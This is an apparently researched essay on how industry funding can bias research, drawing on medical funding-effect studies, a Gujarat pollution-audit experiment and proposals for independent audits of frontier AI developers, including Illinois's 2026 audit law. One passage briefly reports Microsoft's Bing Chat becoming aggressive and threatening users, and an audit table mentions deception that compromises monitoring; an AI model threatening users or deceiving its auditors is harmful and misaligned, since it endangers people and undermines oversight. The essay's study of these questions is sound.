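Anthropic and VulnCheck reached different counts of repaired flaws because they defined a repair differently, and each had a commercial reason to prefer its own definition. Research involves many choices like this, and a company that pays for research on its own product can make many of them itself. Critics can therefore object to self-funded safety work without accusing anyone of lying, because the public can get a mistaken picture even when every researcher reports honestly.

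Holman and Bruner argue in *Experimentation by industrial selection* that industry money can bias a whole scientific community without corrupting any of its members. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to technology companies, with examples mostly from Meta, Google and X. Their selected cases help explain how influence works but are weak evidence of how common it is.

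### Choosing the questions and the yardsticks

A sponsor can pay for sound research on questions that draw attention away from its product, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial distraction". Facebook argued in its own study that users did more than its algorithm to cause political polarization. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing misleading posts. These findings may all be correct, but if most of the money goes into studying users, regulators learn little about how platforms decide what to show them.

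A similar complaint applies to defence projects. They treat attackers as the source of harm and the developer as a supplier of the remedy, and patching does not show whether the developer should have released its model. Supporters can reply that the attackers are real and the patches help regardless. Still, a funder that prefers such projects will produce more knowledge about weaknesses in other people's systems than about its own products.

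Researchers also choose how to measure an effect. They usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Meta's researchers used a looser limit of 10% in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. A stricter study of the 2020 US election, by Meta and academics, corrected for the number of outcomes it tested. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform. Before the correction, the probability of chance alone producing a result at least that strong was 1.5%, well below the usual 5% limit. The correction raised the figure to 7.6%, and the team treated the result as not significant.

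The correction was good practice, because a team that tests many outcomes will find a few effects by chance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to requiring less evidence for a benefit than for a harm. Different teams ran the two studies, so this double standard could have arisen without anyone planning it.

In another example, X, then called Twitter, tested whether fact-checking notes written by users reduce the spread of misleading posts. The researchers measured sharing only after a note had appeared, and found a meaningful drop. Most of the sharing had happened by then, so the effect on a post's total spread was probably much smaller. OpenAI's figures for Daybreak have a similar weakness because they mostly count users or discoveries.

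### Funding people who already agree

A company can also shift the balance of a field by funding sincere researchers whose methods happen to suit it. Suppose a product causes a certain harm, and 100 researchers each publish one study a year on whether it does. Half use a method that detects the harm 80% of the time, and half use one that detects it 20% of the time, so 50 of the 100 studies report harm. The manufacturer then funds the second group, and each of its members starts publishing three studies a year. Only 70 of 200 studies, or 35%, now report harm. The numbers are invented, but a shift like this can happen without anyone being dishonest or changing a method or an opinion, and without the manufacturer asking to see a draft.

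When a company funds researchers whose methods favour its products, their influence can grow over time, because researchers who publish more get better jobs, train more students and review more of other people's papers. Something like this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to find the drugs safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent. A large trial later found that some of the drugs raised the death rate. Holman and Bruner warn that adding independent funding can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. This is plausible because a neutral funder that rewards past publications would often reward the researchers whom company money had helped to publish more.

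Selection was more visible in Meta's research on the 2020 election. The two academics who led the project already had ties to Meta. They chose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta programme, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". A researcher with a very different idea of how to study the platform would have had little chance of joining, though that doesn't make the published results wrong.

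AI developers that fund outside safety research will probably choose people who think the developer's general approach can succeed. A researcher who believes that nobody should build frontier models is unlikely to propose a project that OpenAI wants to fund. OpenAI reviews the Rosalind Biodefense proposals itself, so it could favour people who share its approach without having a formal rule.

### Controlling data and access

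Unlike companies in most industries, technology companies hold nearly all the data about their products' effects. In the mid-2010s, most social media platforms let researchers collect data automatically, but they later restricted or ended that access. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers relied on to follow public posts. X ended affordable academic access and told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

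Access on a company's terms also has problems. Academics who joined Social Science One, Meta's data-sharing programme, waited almost two years for the data. They had written several papers before anyone discovered that a large group of users was missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta left these users out deliberately. But Meta had little reason to hurry or to check the data carefully, and the researchers had no other dataset to compare it with.

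A current project between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, will give four laboratories data about teenage users, but the laboratories are not allowed to ask what content the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Outside researchers who cannot see content cannot test whether such exposure does harm, so they may correctly report that they found nothing even if it does.

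The company can also change the product during a study. While academics were measuring misleading content around the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against such content and did not tell them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on a factory's chimneys only while inspectors measure the pollution. (Meta may well have acted because of the election and not because of the study, but the effect on the measurements was the same.)

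For AI models the dependence goes further, since researchers need the companies' products even for work unrelated to them. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, sampled 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language processing. Eighty-seven used a pre-trained model, and companies had built nearly all of those models. Only about 13% of papers in the field's main archive that year had an industry author, but industry had produced most of the datasets, models and top results from 2022 that the sampled papers relied on. Aitken and colleagues say this does not prove corporate capture. Sharing a model also helps academics who could never afford to train one. But a company can block a line of research by withdrawing a model or declining to share it.

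### Holding back results

A company that studies its own product does not have to publish what it finds. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health. Four Meta staff members later gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including those who lied about their age to use its virtual-reality headsets. They said that Meta had deleted evidence and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

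Selective publication can mislead even when each published paper is accurate. Facebook employees published a study in which a measure against hate speech appeared to work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, although the company has presumably tried some. If a company tests 20 useless measures, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, it should expect one apparent success on average. If it publishes only that result, readers can't tell it from a real success.

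*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how Microsoft handled Bing Chat, a chatbot released in February 2023 that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but didn't publish a report on the technical and organisational decisions behind it. Such a report could have helped other developers, but it would have done nothing for Microsoft's public relations. The law can also encourage silence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might later show the document to a jury. If a company follows this advice, there may be no internal report for anyone to leak.

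Frontier developers sometimes publish unwelcome results, such as Anthropic's patch counts for Glasswing. But outsiders see only the results a company chose to release, so they cannot tell what share of all its unwelcome results were published.

### Gaining credibility from recipients

A company can improve its reputation by giving money to a respected university or charity, whatever the research finds. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice in AI, and civil liberties groups and universities joined. Some people involved concluded that the nonprofits had no real power in the partnership and mainly lent the companies legitimacy. Access Now, a human rights organisation, left after finding that the partnership had not changed how its member companies behaved.

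*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) collects examples of technology companies using research to serve their own interests, including several from Google. Google has pointed to the hundreds of papers it has published on responsible AI, and a former member of its policy staff described deliberately using a professor to influence policy. Leaked documents also showed Google telling its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some research. Google has accepted that funding can bias research when it suited the company, questioning the work of a critical group, the Campaign for Accountability, because Google's rival Oracle paid for it.

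Readers could discount such research if they knew who had paid for it, but in AI they often don't know. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched more than 10,000 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Between 15% and 20% of the papers written only by academics thanked a company, often for funding, but only three of all the papers searched contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. A conflict of interest here means that a researcher's duty to report truthfully is at odds with the researcher's own gain or the funder's. The search looked for particular words, so it would have missed statements phrased differently, though probably not thousands of them.

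In 2024, seventeen researchers published an article asking governments to hold strong AI regulation to a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies, which the article did not disclose. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had other affiliations, without naming them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not always correct for it. Hagendorff and Meding describe experiments in which people who were told about an expert's conflict did not discount the advice enough and sometimes trusted the expert more. Experts who had disclosed a conflict could also feel freer to exaggerate.

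### The comparison with the tobacco industry

Abdalla and Abdalla went furthest in comparing technology companies to tobacco companies. They identified four aims behind the tobacco industry's funding: to look socially responsible, to influence what universities do, to influence which questions scientists ask, and to find sympathetic academics who could help in public debates. They looked for similar behaviour by 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

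"The Grey Hoodie Project" used public CVs to trace financial ties between large technology companies and computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 faculty who had written on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received research money or awards from one of the companies. Including student fellowships and past jobs raised the count to 32 (97%).

The 97% figure covers a person's whole career, so an internship years earlier counts the same as a large current grant. The funding of another 16 ethics researchers was unknown. The same data weaken the idea that companies singled out ethicists. Among AI faculty in general, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money, the same 58% as among ethicists. Industry money seems to have reached the whole field. This is still a problem if society wants independent critics, but it looks more like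 general dependence than the targeted recruitment that tobacco companies practised.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that the incentives distort research whatever technology companies intend. They make no claim about intent itself, because no archive exists for technology companies like the internal documents that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release, from which historians know what tobacco executives intended. They also accept that the harms of AI are harder to identify than deaths from smoking, and that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

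Casper and colleagues extend the argument from research to regulation. Companies in several industries have responded to signs of harm by asking for more research before governments act. If AI companies control much of the evidence about AI, a government that waits for strong evidence lets those companies influence when it acts. Casper and colleagues think weak evidence is a reason to adopt reporting and documentation rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence, though they accept that it can be a reason to delay rules on what developers may build.

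This is a good argument against treating a company's silence as reassurance, but it does not show that the missing evidence would be damning. A developer that has found nothing worrying can look the same from outside as one that has hidden something, and the remedy Casper and colleagues propose would help tell them apart.

### How large the effect is in medicine

The cases above show that sponsors can influence research without fraud. Measuring how much they do requires comparing many sponsored studies with many unsponsored ones, as medical researchers have done for decades. They have found that research favours its sponsor more often than comparable research without that sponsor does, and they call this difference the funding effect.

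Research on sugary drinks offers a small example. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. A systematic review gathers and assesses the existing studies on a question. One review reached separate conclusions for adults and children, so there were 18 in all. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had funded each review.

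Five of the six conclusions from reviews with food-industry ties (83%) were that there was no clear link between sugary drinks and weight gain, compared with two of the twelve from other reviews (17%). Reviews with industry ties were therefore five times as likely to reach the conclusion that suited the industry (a risk ratio of 5, where 1 would mean no difference). The true ratio is uncertain because there were so few reviews, and the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 1.3 to 19.3.

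Some studies report an odds ratio instead, which can look much larger. The odds of an event are the number of cases where it happened divided by the number where it did not. Here the odds are 5 to 1 for reviews with industry ties and 2 to 10 for the others. Dividing 5 by 0.2 gives an odds ratio of 25 from the same reviews.

In the best-known study of tobacco funding, published in 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined why 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking disagreed. After they allowed for the articles' quality, topic, year and peer review, only an author's ties to the tobacco industry predicted the conclusion that passive smoking is harmless. The odds ratio was 88. In terms of risk, the effect was smaller but still very large, with industry-tied reviewers about seven times as likely as others to reach that conclusion.

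The broadest evidence concerns drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Two narrower studies are *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016), which looked at reviews of artificial sweeteners and weight, and *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which covers 409 prominent trials with at least some industry funding.

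| Study | Outcome that suits the sponsor | With industry money or ties | Comparison group | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | Drug or device works | Combined from 25 papers | Combined from 25 papers | Risk ratio 1.27 (1.17–1.37) |
| Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues | No clear link between sugary drinks and weight gain | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 | Risk ratio 5.0 (1.29–19.34) |
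| Barnes and Bero | Passive smoking is not harmful | 29 of 31 | 10 of 75 | Odds ratio 88.4 (16.4–476.5) |
| Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero | Results favour artificial sweeteners | 3 of 4 | 1 of 23 | Risk ratio 17.25 (2.34–127.29) |
| *Most Cited Clinical Trials* | Results favour the sponsor's treatment | 279 of 303, industry money only | 85 of 106, industry and other money | Odds ratio 2.9 (1.5–5.4) |

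A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies had results favouring a drug, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The ratio for overall conclusions was slightly higher, at 1.34. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. It had only four papers on whether sponsored studies play down side effects, which was too few to tell.

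Standard measures of bias did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, suggests looking for the cause in how researchers frame the question, how they carry out the study, and whether they publish it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe much the same routes of influence in technology research.

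### Whether funding causes the difference

None of these researchers could assign funding at random, so they measured an association. Drug companies pay for large trials mostly after early tests have gone well, so they may back more drugs that work. Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 could partly reflect those good choices rather than bias.

This explanation works less well for the reviews. Every reviewer in the sugary-drinks study addressed the same question and could draw on largely the same published research, so a sponsor had no better product to back. Rival industries funded four of the sweetener reviews, and all four reached conclusions unfavourable to sweeteners. Each group is tiny, but the pattern is what one would expect if the conclusions depended on the funder rather than the product. In figures that Mandrioli and colleagues corrected in 2020, 18 of 22 reviews by people with food-industry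 conflicts of interest reached favourable conclusions, compared with 1 of 9 by people without them.

The sponsors might instead have chosen reviewers who already agreed with them, in which case the money changed nobody's mind. This hardly matters to someone reading the literature, since it is the same selection effect as in the example with 100 researchers. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledge that independent researchers can have prejudices too, but think this is less likely to explain their result, partly because later large trials in children also linked sugary drinks to weight gain.

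The ratios are much larger for reviews than for drug trials, though the samples are too different for a strict comparison. A plausible reason is that a trial follows a fixed protocol, while a reviewer has to judge which studies deserve weight. If so, sponsors' influence increases with the amount of discretion researchers have.

### What researchers have measured in AI

The best recent data on AI concern which topics researchers choose. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With an AI model's help, they classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that appear once people use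 a system, such as medical errors, misinformation, persuasion and copyright violations.

Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with these risks. After splitting credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues counted 8 company papers on misinformation and 53 from universities, although universities published only about 2.3 times as many papers overall. They found no papers from either group on addiction to AI systems or relationships with them, even though families had already sued the companion service Character.AI. Company safety research concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release.

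Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives play a part, because the companies know most about the harm their products cause and have the least reason to publicise it. Their data fit this explanation, though imperfectly. The gap between 4% and 6% is small, and universities mostly neglected the same subjects. Companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, against the universities' 28, so they did more than their share of the research on one risk that embarrasses them. Safety and reliability also made up 16% of company research, compared with 12% of university research.

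Strauss and colleagues mention another explanation for the focus on testing before release. Many people at these companies believe that the worst dangers lie in the models and could be catastrophic. Someone who sincerely believed this would choose much the same topics as someone protecting sales. The older study by Hagendorff and Meding is also mildly reassuring, because it found that industry papers discussed social impact at least as much as academic papers did.

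These studies count topics, financial ties and citations. None compares what developer-funded and independent researchers find when they examine the same model, as a measurement like Cochrane's would require. Such a comparison is easier in medicine, where most trial reports declare their funding and many trials in a field are similar enough to combine. AI researchers rarely declare conflicts, and safety tests vary from one model to the next. The medical figures are therefore only an analogy for AI safety, and they do not show that developers' safety results are biased by 27% or any other amount.

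The direction of any bias is also less clear than it was for tobacco. Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, while some leaders of AI companies insist that theirs is. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) offers the cynical reading that companies stress the danger so that governments will see them as the only people able to deal with it. VulnCheck made a similar complaint when it accused Anthropic of exaggerating the threat from software flaws. A developer might therefore gain from making its model look powerful and its safeguards look adequate, so readers would have to watch for both.

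The funding effect matters less when outsiders can check the work. A maintainer can test a patch without trusting Anthropic, and VulnCheck could challenge the repair count because Anthropic had published its ledger. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release takes far more judgement, and the developer holds most of the evidence. In that respect it is more like the reviews of sugary drinks than a drug trial, so the funding effect is a greater worry when developers judge their own models than when they help other people fix flaws.

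## The case for taking developers' money but not their control

An outside examiner could make the judgements that readers can't trust a developer to make about its own model. Somebody has to pay the examiner, and developers have much of the money. People who take the middle position would let developers pay, because they think the source of the money matters less than who selects the examiner, who sets the fee and who can dismiss the examiner after an unwelcome report.

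### When the audited company hires its auditor

In most auditing, the company being audited hires and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they knew of no audit market that worked any other way. Audits of company accounts, food safety, timber and carbon offsets all worked this way. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency attracts more work. If both sides expect a favourable report, the auditor can also save money by not taking the measurements.

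*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest treatment of this problem for AI. It proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims using information the public cannot see. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

Outside assessors are now funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues think an assessor's fee should never depend on its findings, but they don't consider this rule sufficient, because the assessor may still believe that its findings will affect whether it gets the next contract. AI assessors also depend on developers for access, so one that wants to test a company's next model needs to stay on good terms with the company, even if the company pays it nothing.

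In an appendix on audits paid for by the company being audited, Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for contracts can reduce auditing to "rubber stamping". They list other possible payers, including insurers, funds run by a regulator, an industry levy and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They recommend none of these because little evidence shows how well they work, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Many of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company, so some of them would gain from a larger audit market.

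### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1995 farmers there went to court because the government had failed to stop the dumping of industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The High Court then ordered heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit and send it to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

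The scheme had several safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and they seem to have paid too little for thorough checking. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

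The researchers worked with the board for two years, starting in 2009, on all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
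- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

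| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

When plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine matter in smoke), but the re-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors reported most readings as just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some cheating continued, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the re-checks found.

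Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest or more skilled auditors. This matters for AI, where skilled people are few and most have some connection to a developer.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. The drop was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although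 Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant slightly exceeded the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest reports changed behaviour where the board acted on them, but findings from the AI grant programmes described earlier carry no such penalties.

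Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They tested the new rules as a package, so they could not measure each part's effect. Reported pollution rose sharply just when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. The fee was also almost twice what other plants paid. The researchers could largely rule out this extra income as the cause, because firms that worked under both sets of rules had it in either case.

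The researchers expected the parts of the new rules to depend on one another. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody re-checks the work, and re-checks are less effective if a plant can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Plants under the new rules neither chose their auditor nor paid for the audit, so the experiment cannot show that selection matters more than the source of the money.

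Gujarat's later system would be a closer test of the middle position. According to J-PAL, the board has used software to assign auditors at random since 2015, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the board had still not introduced on-site re-checks four years later. Neither organisation reports how accurate the audits have been since the change. Two other Indian states considered similar reforms but kept their existing rules.

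### How much an audit can establish

An AI audit can be anything from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. They also give very rough cost estimates.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months and relies heavily on the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
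| 2, moderate | Spends months on internal documents, staff interviews and logs, and repeats some of the company's own tests | Sophisticated fraud, or problems outside the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Monitors the company for several years, with full access to its models and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
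| 4, very high | Verifies hardware and records continuously, to a standard that could support a treaty between rival states | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. They insist that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit only at level 3 and above. At level 2 they ask for weaker protections, such as cooling-off periods and a spread of clients.

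This makes some sense, because a level 1 audit does not claim to catch a company that lies. But it lets developers choose and pay for all the audits the paper recommends in the near term. The Gujarat results suggest that this arrangement could make even a simple measurement unreliable. Cost is not much of an obstacle to a better one, since $5 million a year would be 1% of a company's revenue if it took in $500 million.

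### Ways to pay and choose an examiner

Disclosure is the easiest reform. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside assessors, has a standard that requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Published contract terms can also show who controlled a report's timing and wording. Disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to please the client, and readers may still trust the report too much, as in the experiments Hagendorff and Meding described.

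Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that come from jobs rather than fees. An assessor who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to go easy on it, and one who has just left may have to examine former colleagues' work. Requiring people to wait before moving in either direction reduces these problems but also shrinks an already small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI, and many experts own shares in developers. They propose letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no direct stake in the company.

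Other professions also limit an auditor's dependence on any one client, often treating independence as in doubt once that client provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. A firm that specialises in frontier AI would struggle to stay below that share because there are so few developers to audit.

Some assessors refuse developers' money. AVERI does, though it accepts free access to their models, according to the research group MINT Lab. This removes the fear of losing a fee but not the fear of losing access. The assessor also needs donors, and donations may not cover a yearly audit of every large developer.

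Brundage has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". An outside body would assign the auditor and ideally set the fee, and the developer would pay it. This prevents a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor or dropping a strict one, and Gujarat has shown that a state can run such a system. Running one would be harder in AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to choose from, and random assignment achieves little if only two or three firms can do the work. An auditor also needs time to understand a complicated client, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in such fields. Developers would also have a strong interest in influencing whoever makes the assignments.

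With pooled funding, an assessor no longer depends on a single company. That helps most when a finding would embarrass only one developer, and less when a finding, such as evidence that a common training method is unsafe, would hurt all of them. Contributors to a voluntary pool can also stop giving, and together they may influence its decisions, as the AI Safety Fund's company donors could through the Frontier Model Forum.

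Developers can't choose to stop paying a compulsory levy, and it also reaches companies that would otherwise give nothing. Even a low rate, such as 0.1% of revenue, would raise $500,000 from a developer with $500 million in revenue, about the price of a level 1 audit, and $10 million from one with $10 billion, probably enough for the deepest audit. But a levy needs legislation, and companies can lobby over the rate and who controls the fund.

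An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it should want an accurate report more than a flattering one. But the policy limits how much it can lose. If that limit is $100 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, also point out that insurers have no trusted outside assessments to use in judging catastrophic AI risks. Auditing may therefore have to develop before insurers can pay for much of it.

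Public funding would free assessors from developers' money. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Developers cannot cut that budget, but a government can, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. The institute's American counterpart has far fewer resources. Public funding also does not give assessors a right of access, and developers have mostly taken part in outside evaluations voluntarily.

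### Financial auditing and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Auditing provides another test, because the United States changed who supervises auditors but not who pays them. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under a new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may perform the audits, and it can investigate and fine auditors. The act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients, since a firm that also earns consulting fees has more to lose by upsetting a client.

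Companies continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

The results are hard to judge. Brundage and colleagues write that financial auditing had descended into rubber stamping before the 2008 crisis, which came six years after the act. Duflo and colleagues also took the crisis as a sign that auditors' conflicts of interest were a real concern. If they are right, supervision was not enough. But neither paper measures the accuracy of audits before and after 2002, and audits might have been worse without the new board. Smaller rules may help too. Brundage and colleagues cite research finding that financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings.

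Credit ratings are more informative about the effect of who pays, because some rating agencies charge the companies they rate and others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. This is evidence that who pays matters, at least when the payer can take its business elsewhere.

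Brundage and colleagues want a version of the oversight board for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want research into new ways of paying auditors, so they seem to think the Sarbanes-Oxley model is insufficient.

### The audits Illinois will require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually.

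Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other apart from the fee, which cannot depend on the results. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the auditor has a right to see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the safety documents that developers must publish. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

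The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. No state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, according to DLA Piper (2026).

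Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to outside verification. The right of access is an advance, because assessors have so far depended on developers' goodwill. But Illinois lets developers choose their auditors, much as the failed scheme in Gujarat did, so a developer that dislikes its auditor's report in 2028 can hire someone else in 2029. Gujarat's original scheme was stricter in some respects, since its auditors needed a certificate and could lose it. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) note that Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for AI auditors, though they run an AI assurance company that could benefit from a more formal profession.

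Illinois may still get better audits than Gujarat did. Only a few well-known companies will commission them, many people will read the published versions, and an auditor who signs a misleading report risks its reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in concentrated markets, but say recent American history suggests it is not reliable without oversight. The act's penalties are also small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass while selling a dangerous model.

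Illinois could fix the selection problem without abandoning the law. It already plans to charge large developers pro rata fees to pay for administering the act. The state could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each developer and recover the cost through similar fees. That would resemble Gujarat's current system, and adding re-checks would bring it close to the one Duflo and colleagues tested.

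The FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal, would go further on qualifications. Freedman and Hadfield, who support it, described in August 2026 how licensed Independent Verification Organizations would judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, a more demanding test than whether the developer followed the framework. Their article does not address who would choose or pay these organisations, and Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

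### Objections from both sides

Critics of industry funding can object that money pooled from all the developers is still industry money. Even if the money passes through a fund, auditors paid from a levy on developers have a reason to want the AI industry to grow, and are unlikely to conclude that nobody should build frontier models.

But much of the bias from industry funding comes from companies choosing who receives it. If the manufacturer in the earlier example with 100 researchers had paid into a fund that picked researchers by lottery, both groups would have published more, and the share of studies reporting harm would have stayed at 50% on average. Holman and Bruner's warning would still apply if the fund instead rewarded past publications.

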